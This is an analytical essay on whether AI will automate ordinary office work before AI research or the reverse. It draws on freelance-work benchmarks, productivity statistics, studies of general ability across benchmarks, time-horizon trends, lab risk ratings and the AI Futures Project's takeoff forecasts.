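Critics of the essay replied that its statistics describe human research. Scientists take nearly three decades to raise and train, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. Doubling a research budget has never doubled the number of gifted scientists, so past spending may be a poor guide to what abundant AI researchers could do.

Erdil and Barnett had partly anticipated this. They pointed out that researchers have already automated much of their programming and bought plenty of labour-saving equipment, yet scientific progress did not accelerate sharply. That argument was fair in March 2025. It is now weaker for AI research because of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, though nothing similar has happened in biology.

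Another reply is that economic value and strategic effect are different. A government worried about a rival would probably automate research on chips, hacking and weapons before shops, even if automating shops would add more to national income. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly 0.25% of American economic output from 1942 to 1945, and it changed the balance of power for decades. But most of that money paid for factories rather than research.

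Measured output can also leave out much of what people care about. A cure for cancer might be worth far more to patients than it would add to the economy. Barnett replied that he wasn't ranking new technology below other things. New technology depends on builders, technicians and equipment makers as well as researchers, and he thinks automating all of their work would advance it more than automating research alone.

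The two kinds of automation are also hard to separate. If AI researchers build a model that can replace bookkeepers, the gain appears in the statistics as cheaper bookkeeping, although AI research made it possible. Erdil and Barnett would stress the opposite connection, because they expect AI progress to come mainly from more computing power, which sales of AI for ordinary work help pay for. Both connections seem real, so it is hard to single out either kind of work as the one that matters.

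### Does research need every other skill?

To show how broad a researcher's job is, Erdil and Barnett took a medical scientist's tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations. They guessed which ones an AI could do with abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code.

| Task, in shortened form | Importance | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling toxic materials safely | 92 | No |
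| Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No |
| Planning and directing studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardising doses and manufacturing methods | 82 | Yes |
| Developing research methods and instruments | 78 | No |
| Teaching medicine and laboratory methods | 78 | Yes |
| Studying health and how bodies work | 77 | No |
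| Writing journal articles | 75 | Yes |
| Applying for grants | 75 | Yes |
| Investigating how diseases arise and spread | 73 | No |
| Using microscopes and other equipment | 70 | No |
| Working with officials and industry on health standards | 67 | Yes |
| Advising doctors and teachers | 60 | Yes |

Only six of the 14 tasks need reasoning alone, and only one of those is among the five most important. The six have an average importance of 73, compared with 82 for the other eight.

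Some of the labels are debatable, since AI can already do much of the work of planning a study, and teaching involves more than knowing the subject. But the general point holds up well. To do a researcher's whole job, an AI would need to handle samples, operate equipment, manage long projects and work with colleagues, and many other jobs require less than that.

The argument is much weaker for AI research, because AI researchers don't handle tissue samples. An AI that replaced them would still need to use software reliably and keep track of long projects, which would also help it do many office jobs. But it could be good enough for AI research before it was good or cheap enough for those jobs.

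One reason is that researchers are paid more. A model that costs $100 an hour to run would save money if it replaced a researcher who earns $500 an hour, but not if it replaced a clerk who earns $20. Mistakes also matter less in much of AI research, where a company can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one, than in payroll, where every salary has to be right. AI research also has few rules requiring a human to do the work, unlike medicine or law.

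### What did AI researchers expect?

AI researchers used to expect their own job to be among the last to be automated. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when machines would outperform people at various kinds of work. The median answers were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for surgery. The respondents expected AI research to take longer than all three.

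The researchers have a poor record of predicting AI's progress in other research. They expected AI to take until about 2060 to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. AI now does this regularly, while Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco still needs human clerks. The researchers seem to have assumed that work that is hard for people would also be hard for machines.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do them all by 2116. The 69-year gap makes little sense, since occupations are made up of tasks, and these surveys are weak evidence for any particular order.

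### How much freelance work can AI do?

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of ordinary work done on computers. It contains 240 freelance projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good.

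When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, though early coverage, including Import AI (2026), gives 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this result proof that the model can do important work that AI could not do before.

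The higher success rate greatly reduces the cost of each success. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If a model spent the whole budget every time, each success would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, which is more than the average freelancer charged, and about $360 at 41.3%. The client would also have to check which projects had succeeded.

That can be difficult. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen, and a judge had to open the file in the right software to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the AI judge's approvals were therefore mistakes, although it ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

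Projects that took people longer weren't harder for AI. The models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. METR's time horizons may therefore be a good guide to progress in software but a poor one to progress in ordinary work.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that newer models still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee.

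Astra solved nearly every problem in Epoch's hardest mathematics test but couldn't do the everyday work of the people who run the test. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that a research job takes much more than reasoning, although eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent all office work.

### Has automation raised productivity?

If AI were already replacing a lot of ordinary labour, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, though higher than the average of 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

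If AI had let companies produce the same amount with 5% fewer hours of work, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5.3%. Unless something else was lowering productivity, AI can't have saved nearly that much labour across the economy in a single year. Total hours worked also rose by 0.2%, which doesn't look like mass replacement of workers.

There are hints of a larger effect. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and that quarter accounted for about half of the year's productivity growth. Over the year, productivity rose 5.0% at corporations outside finance but fell 0.1% in manufacturing, as one might expect if AI mostly helped with office work. Workers' share of output was the lowest since records began in 1947. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and none of these numbers separates AI from other causes.

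The figures also end in September, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Companies take time to adopt even a model that works well, because they have to reorganise work around it and decide who checks the results. So although productivity statistics are a good measure of how much AI has changed the economy, they are a poor guide to how many jobs it could do.

So far, AI has transformed mathematics and probably doubled the pace of progress at one leading AI company, while the wider economy looks fairly normal. This looks different from the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, in which waves of automation would displace large numbers of workers before AI dramatically accelerated science or technology. But they were mainly describing what would come before explosive economic growth or a revolution in medicine, and neither has happened yet.

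### Why partial automation leaves the order open

Their prediction about timing is about whole jobs, but most of the evidence from 2026 is about parts of jobs. In August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. That work is being automated faster than the work in most offices, but people could remain essential to the rest of Anthropic's research and development for years.

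Suppose AI can do 60% of AI research and 30% of office work next year, and 95% of AI research and 80% of office work three years later. If the last 5% of AI research consists of choosing research directions and takes another six years, while the last 20% of office work takes only three, AI will be able to do all of the office work first, even though AI research was well ahead on both earlier dates.

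Scores on the Remote Labor Index have the same limitation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on it wouldn't mean AI could do entire digital professions, because the projects are clearly defined and fairly self-contained. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

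Partial automation is more relevant to Erdil and Barnett's other claim, that ordinary work will be AI's main contribution at every stage. If AI saves a million office workers an hour a day, the benefit is immediate, even if it never replaces any of them. The same is true if AI doubles the pace of AI research while people still choose the direction. The first benefit is easier to measure in dollars, but the second could make all the abilities of later models arrive sooner.

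Testing the timing claim would require comparing the same models on both kinds of work. Erdil and Barnett would be wrong about the order if an AI company no longer needed human researchers but its models still couldn't run the payroll or design a decent graphic, and right if the models could do nearly every other desk job at the company while it still needed people to choose its experiments.

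## Do abilities in different fields rise together?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If a model scores higher than other models on science questions, it will probably also score higher on coding and office tasks. But AI could still overtake people in one field years before another, because a model can improve in every field at once and still be much closer to human level in some than in others.

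### How do researchers measure general ability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's scores on many tests to one number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind it. A model with capability C should score 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where α describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is 50% if C equals D. It is 88% if α is 0.1 and C is 20 points above D. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

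Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number per model predicts its scores very well across 39 tests. It would predict them badly if skill at maths had nothing to do with skill at coding.

Principal component analysis can check this without assuming a single ability from the start. It puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If there are k tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the best sum accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. That is 8% for 12 unrelated tests and 81% for 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79. When one sum accounts for most of the variation and gives every test a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor.

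*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found almost exactly this pattern in real scores. The study used 12 tests and 96 model configurations from July 2026, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate configuration. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation.

Other studies differ on how much of the variation in models' test scores a single factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with signs of up to two further factors. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across 19 models and five tests. For comparison, a general factor typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests.

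Epoch AI's own figure is only about half. Its tests include videos, games and operating a desktop computer, while Krakauer's five tests are all text questions and short programs with definite answers. The size of the general factor depends a lot on which tests researchers include. None of these studies includes a test of running a warehouse or growing cells.

Within exams, the subject seems to matter little. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined how 29 models answered 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. The subject of a question explained 3.5% of the variation in the main components. A model that was good at the chemistry questions was generally good at the history questions too, though the sample was too small to rule out weak subject-specific abilities.

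### Is it an ability or just the calendar?

If someone tested children aged 4 to 16 on arithmetic, vocabulary and the long jump, all three scores would rise together because older children do better at each. But practising the long jump wouldn't improve a child's arithmetic.

The general factor among AI models could partly arise in the same way. A model from 2019 is worse at nearly everything than one from 2025, so scores on different tests tend to correlate when the models come from many different years. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

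Zhu tried to remove the effect by subtracting from each score what the model's release date would predict. The general factor then accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the tests have in common, down from 74.5%, though the true fall could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points. Models released at the same time still seem to differ mainly in overall ability. That makes sense if some companies have more computing power or better training methods, which help with most tasks.

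Whatever its cause, the trend over time is a large part of the answer to whether abilities in different fields will keep rising together. It should not affect a company's choice between two current models.

The other half is how far AI is from human level in each field, which we can't learn from these studies. Before looking for a general factor, statisticians rescale every test to have the same average and spread, which removes any comparison with people. That comparison can differ greatly between tests. Most people solve nearly all the picture puzzles in the original ARC-AGI test but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

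### What does one number miss?

Zhu also tested how well scores on some tests predict scores on others. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation on tests meant to resemble paid work. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A model's average score is therefore a good guide to how it compares with other models, even at office work.

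The exceptions can still be large. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, even though Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

Epoch AI looked for a pattern in the differences between models that general ability didn't explain. Models scored high on the next component if they were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents.

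Newer data suggest that a company can close such a gap. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models were still better at software than their general scores implied, but that the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. According to Epoch AI, the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point is less than four weeks of progress.

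Krakauer found signs that abilities were rising together less closely. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. But the later group contained only four models, so almost any small change in the sample could have moved the result a lot.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it helps everywhere. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at the board game go but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one because learning to predict ordinary web text made them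 better at many tasks that had needed specialised systems.

Both worlds produce similar test scores, but a field that nobody pays to improve would keep up with the others in the deep world and fall behind in the contingent world. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent view. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more convincing, since they would have less reason to buy practice problems for particular industries if general training were enough.

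### Does training in one field improve another?

A more direct way to find out whether abilities rise together is to train a model in one field and test it in others. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at maths improved little in other fields.

They then ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems alone, each with a different method. Training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts produced gains that carried over well to other fields. The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the subject, perhaps because training a model on its own attempts changes less of what it learned before.

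Another 2025 experiment, by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, used reinforcement learning on 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas. Maths, code and science improved easily when the model trained on other areas. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do and reasoning about tables improved much only when the model trained on them directly. The researchers attribute this to pretraining data, which contains plenty of maths, code and science but far less of the other three. On this view, reinforcement learning in one field helps a model use knowledge it already has in another, but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

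If that also holds for the largest models, training on code should help with hacking, because the internet is full of code and descriptions of past attacks. It should help much less with working out why a conveyor belt keeps jamming, which few people write about in detail. But both experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and tested them only on tasks done on a computer. Frontier developers rarely publish such controlled experiments, so outsiders don't know how much their models' gains in one field come from training in another.

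General progress can also make special preparation unnecessary. OpenAI gave a version of its o1 model extra training in programming and hand-made strategies for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. That version scored 213 points with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The later o3 model scored 396 on the same problems with the same limit and no hand-made strategies. But o3 had also been trained in programming, so this was mostly progress within one field.

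### Did hacking ability come from general progress?

Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its Mythos models to better general reasoning, not special security training, according to Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* OpenAI, by contrast, said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had trained directly to find software flaws.

A model that learns to repair programs has to learn to find their mistakes, some of which are security flaws. Anthropic could therefore have taught Mythos many of the skills needed for hacking without ever giving it a hacking exercise.

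The kind of reasoning that exams measure can't be the whole explanation either. Citizen Hacker measures the ability behind Mythos's hacking with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Mythos scored 94.5%, barely above the 94.3% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in security, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Either the science questions had become too easy to separate the best models, or hacking depends more on other skills, such as writing code and keeping track of a long task.

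Anthropic's general scores also seem to have jumped with Mythos, so not all of those seven months were specific to security. Progress was uneven even within security. Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks. It was less clear whether Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws for a given amount of money, because companies started spending far more on the search at the same time.

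### How do time horizons compare across fields?

Time horizons give a rougher but more useful comparison, because they measure AI by how long people need to do the same tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from existing tests in several fields. In software, competition maths and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. These horizons were doubling every two to six months.

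Models' horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast, which put models roughly two years behind on these tasks. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

These estimates are noisy. Many tests had no human times, so METR had to estimate how long the tasks would take people. The method didn't work for videos, because models did almost as well on long ones as on short ones. METR also had few examples of fields with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in such fields or stays behind.

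In security, the AI Security Institute estimates a doubling every 4.7 months. This isn't directly comparable with METR's figures, because it uses 80% reliability instead of 50%. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted, and that the institute couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the general index for maths, software and security, but scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. They can therefore show a sudden jump in one field, but not which field is growing fastest over the long term.

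### Why does equal growth give different arrival dates?

If two fields improve at the same rate, the one that starts behind stays behind. If its time horizon is k times shorter and both horizons double every T months, it will take log₂ k doublings, or T × log₂ k months, to reach the other field's present level.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3.6-month doubling time for METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, a field eight times behind needs three doublings and reaches the same level about 11 months later. The table compares this with the seven-month doubling that METR originally found for software and the 20-month doubling for self-driving.

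| How far behind the field is | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 11 months | 21 months | 60 months |
| 30 times | 18 months | 34 months | 98 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months | 133 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months | 70 months | 199 months |

How long AI in one field lags behind another depends much more on the slower field's growth rate than on the size of the gap. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference would mean a delay of only three years if horizons in every field doubled every 3.6 months, but more than 16 years if the slower field improved at the rate of self-driving.

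AI may also need a longer horizon to match people in some fields than in others. Suppose it needs to handle 40-hour tasks to match them at breaking into networks, but 1,000-hour projects, or about six months of full-time work, to match them at AI research. Even if its horizon were always the same in both fields, that horizon would have to grow 25-fold between the first milestone and the second. If it doubled every 3.6 months, that would take about 17 months.

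Measurement errors shift these dates, but not by much if growth is fast. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would change the lag by about four months if it affected only one of two fields. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, which would change the lag by another month or two. Fithian found that some multiples are much easier to achieve than others, so a field where AI handles three-minute tasks might reach 30 minutes unusually fast and then slow down. A quick start therefore wouldn't show that the field was about to catch up.

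These calculations don't apply if progress in the lagging field stops, or if the tasks in that field that take people longer aren't also harder for AI. They also treat a 50% success rate as equally useful in every field, although mistakes do far more harm in some fields than in others.

### Is hacking two levels ahead of AI research?

OpenAI rates different kinds of risk on the same two levels, High and Critical, which makes its safety ratings look like a common measure. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in security in February 2026. Both ratings were precautions, since OpenAI didn't have firm proof that either model had reached the High threshold.

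Seven months after the second of these, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in security, although the model tested below High in AI self-improvement. The security rating is two levels above the one for AI research, but the levels measure different things in each field, as these shortened definitions from OpenAI's April 2025 framework show.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
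| Security | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits flaws of practical importance | Finds and exploits serious flaws in many hardened systems, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer for every researcher | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

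The security levels describe what a model can do to a target. For AI self-improvement, the High level describes how much a model helps a whole company, and one way to reach Critical is to make that company progress five times as fast for several months. A model could be very good at individual research tasks without speeding up the company that much, because people and computing power might still limit its progress.

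Different definitions of Critical would have reversed the order of OpenAI's ratings for the same models. By the spring of 2026, models had already found new ways to speed up AI training code without human help, so they would have reached Critical in self-improvement if OpenAI had defined it that way. No model would have reached Critical in security by September if the definition had been a fivefold rise in successful attacks worldwide.

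Comparing ratings within one field makes more sense, as long as the definitions stay the same. A rise from a precautionary High to Critical in seven months is good evidence of fast progress in security, but we can infer very little from it about how much longer AI research will take.

### Why do some abilities lag behind?

Much of the unevenness arises because developers can check a model's answers more easily in some fields than in others. In METR's latest tests, models did badly when the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task on which good readers may disagree.

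Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, though. A computer can mark nearly all of the software tasks in METR's original collection, yet models still do much worse on some of them than on others that take people the same time.

Training data probably explains part of the difference. Programmers publish a lot of code and discuss their mistakes in public, while a warehouse manager usually settles a dispute with a supplier by phone. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that reinforcement learning works best where pretraining has supplied relevant background. Developers can pay experts to provide missing data, but they have to know it is missing and think it worth buying.

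That makes commercial effort important. AI companies employ thousands of programmers, so better coding models save them money even before they have customers. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but its comparison of fields barely tests the skills they require. Researchers may also prefer to build tests for abilities that are about to improve, because a test on which every model scores zero for years isn't very interesting. That preference would make progress look more even than it is.

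Working in the physical world slows progress in a different way. A self-driving company has to collect much of its data on real roads, where a bad mistake can kill somebody, so its system can't practise as freely as a model can on code. Even controlling a screen can be difficult. OSWorld, which tests models on operating desktop programs, found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had chosen the right action.

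Some of these causes will last longer than others. A company can change its priorities within weeks and buy new data within months. It can use experts or other models to judge answers that a computer can't check, although those judgements cost more or contain more mistakes. Building robots, testing them and repairing what they break will take longer. So gaps between fields where all the work can be done on a computer should close sooner than the gap between those fields and physical work.

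## How fast would superiority in AI research spread to other fields?

An AI that took over all AI research next year still couldn't draft a reliable contract or plan a vaccine trial unless it, or a system it built, learned that work too. Guesses at how long this would take range from a few months to decades. The answer depends largely on how much practice new systems need to become good at a task, and on where they can get that practice.

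### From superhuman researcher to expert at everything

The AI Futures Project defines one milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, as AI that matches the best people at AI research alone, and another, top-expert-dominating AI, as AI that matches them at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *50*, Filan (2026) interviewed Eli Lifland about how the project estimated the time between milestones like these for its *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. Lifland's example was three years of human work done at five times the speed, which would take about seven months.

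He thinks the biggest weakness of this method was its estimate of how long people alone would need, because it is hard to know how to ask people about that. The speed-up is no easier to guess. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, the author couldn't say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. If people alone needed 15 years to cross the gap, the AI would take five years if it were three times as productive, and less than a week if it were a thousand times as productive. A week is far too short, since one large training run takes months, but the method alone doesn't rule it out.

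The project's current model does not model law, medicine or accounting separately either. It tracks research taste, and each forecaster chooses how far an AI's taste must exceed the best human researcher's before the AI counts as top-expert-dominating. They measure that distance in multiples of the gap between a median and a top researcher. If that gap is fourfold, as Lifland most recently estimated, an AI one gap above the top researcher would choose experiments 16 times as well as the median researcher, and an AI two gaps above would choose them 64 times as well.

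We can't work out from this arithmetic whether the AI can write a valid will. The forecasters admit that the conversion is very rough, and they have no data to improve it because no AI has crossed the gap yet.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreements about the time from automated coder to superintelligence are mostly about research. Kokotajlo's central estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste was 3.0 on the model's scale, while Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens that time from 1 year to 1.75 years.

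### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

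METR's study of Anthropic did the most to change the forecasters' minds. They calculated from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. The table shows when different methods now predict that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
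| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The simple extrapolations also go only as far as AI that can do an AI researcher's work. Forecasting later progress requires a good deal of judgement and the project's full model, which includes a rough conversion from research taste to other abilities.

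Together, the two forecasts imply the gap could be very short. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year. If the superhuman researcher did arrive in 2027, it would then have a 62.5% chance of leading to top-expert-dominating AI within the same year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he agrees that AI that can do all digital work would quickly follow, because a company could use the AI researcher to build it. The two forecasts differ more about when the process starts than about how long it takes.

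### Cotra's sequence, from research to production

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a slower schedule that extends into the physical economy. Writing in April 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years (roughly 2028), parity perhaps a couple of years later (roughly 2030) and supremacy within another year (roughly 2031). She thinks that at parity, AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

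AI production comes next, though its dates are less precise. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by about 2036. If AI research reached supremacy in 2031, that would leave about five years to get robots working in enough mines, chip factories and power stations. She made these estimates before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, so AI research may reach supremacy sooner than she estimated.

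The sequence depends heavily on the assumption that AI research will produce systems that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Suppose a robot needs 100,000 demonstrations to learn to repair a type of pump, and a technician can give 50 a day. The training would take 2,000 days, which few companies would pay for. If the robot needed a hundredth as many demonstrations, it would take 20 days. A chip factory and its suppliers use thousands of different machines, so this difference in training time could decide whether automating them is practical.

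People show that it is possible to learn from little data. A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, while self-driving companies have collected data from many millions of miles. But the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the comparison somewhat overstates how little data people need.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* has two versions that answer this question differently. In both, AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2032. In the fast version, it fully automates AI research one month later, then helps invent data-efficient algorithms that work more like a brain. In the slow version, AI can keep learning after training, but progress still depends on data. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of which version is more likely, but it identifies the right uncertainty, which is whether progress will still depend on data once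 AI does the research.

Automated researchers could easily measure data efficiency by training two small models with different methods on the same thousand examples and seeing which did better. They would still have to find out whether the better method worked for large models, and whether a method that worked on text also worked on data from pumps.

### Does an AI researcher need to know law?

An AI researcher's job may be much broader than the name suggests. Someone who wants to improve a model at contract law has to choose suitable cases, decide what a good answer looks like and notice when a well-written clause would fail in court. The same goes for biology. Second Thoughts mentions a Google paper on a medical AI with 50 authors, only eight to ten of whom were experts in machine learning.

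If AI research includes all this knowledge, a system can't be superhuman at the whole job without already being good at law, biology and much else. The abilities would then arrive nearly together, but only because AI would take longer to master all of AI research, not because it would become a good lawyer any sooner.

Second Thoughts reaches a similar conclusion because the work is so varied. The author expects AI to master progressively harder engineering tasks rather than its own development in one generation, and thinks the transition could take years, if not decades. The essay predates most of the progress in this area, but its point about variety still holds.

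The best reply is that researchers often improve models at things they can't do themselves. None of the people who built AlphaGo could beat a go champion. Someone who finds a better way to learn from text can improve a model at law, biology and poetry without studying any of them. A company that needs legal examples can pay lawyers to write them, and it could keep doing so after AI had replaced its researchers. The medical paper may have included doctors as authors for the same reason.

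This reply works well for learning methods but less well for judging the results. It is easy to tell who won a game of go, but a bad contract can look fine for years. An automated researcher might not need to write good contracts, but it would need to recognise them or know whose opinion to trust, which in some subjects is nearly as hard as doing the work.

The abilities could also arrive together because good researchers learn unfamiliar subjects quickly. An AI that could replace the best of them might learn law quickly too, even if it started out knowing very little about it. Lifland told Filan that when the team began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo felt that models were already very good at everything except long tasks with many steps. If that weakness holds AI back in most office jobs, fixing it for AI research would do much to fix it for the others.

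Some weaknesses, such as poor vision, matter much less in AI research than in other fields, though. An AI can do most AI research through text and code, while a radiologist or an architect needs to see well. Developers would have to fix these weaknesses for AI to match experts at virtually everything, and a superhuman AI researcher might arrive first.

### What if only the quick scores improve?

Automated researchers could also improve AI much more in fields with fast, clear feedback than in others. Redwood Research expected AI to handle years-long software projects by the end of 2026 if the results were easy to check, but gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a chance of slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. It therefore thought AI would probably need longer to do all of AI research, let alone the work of every other field.

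A researcher who can test a change to a coding model in an hour can build on the result thousands of times a year. If it takes three months to learn whether a model's advice on a negotiation worked, the researcher gets four attempts a year. Testing the advice in a thousand negotiations at once makes each result much more reliable, but the researcher can still build on the results only four times a year. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report with a related argument, that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

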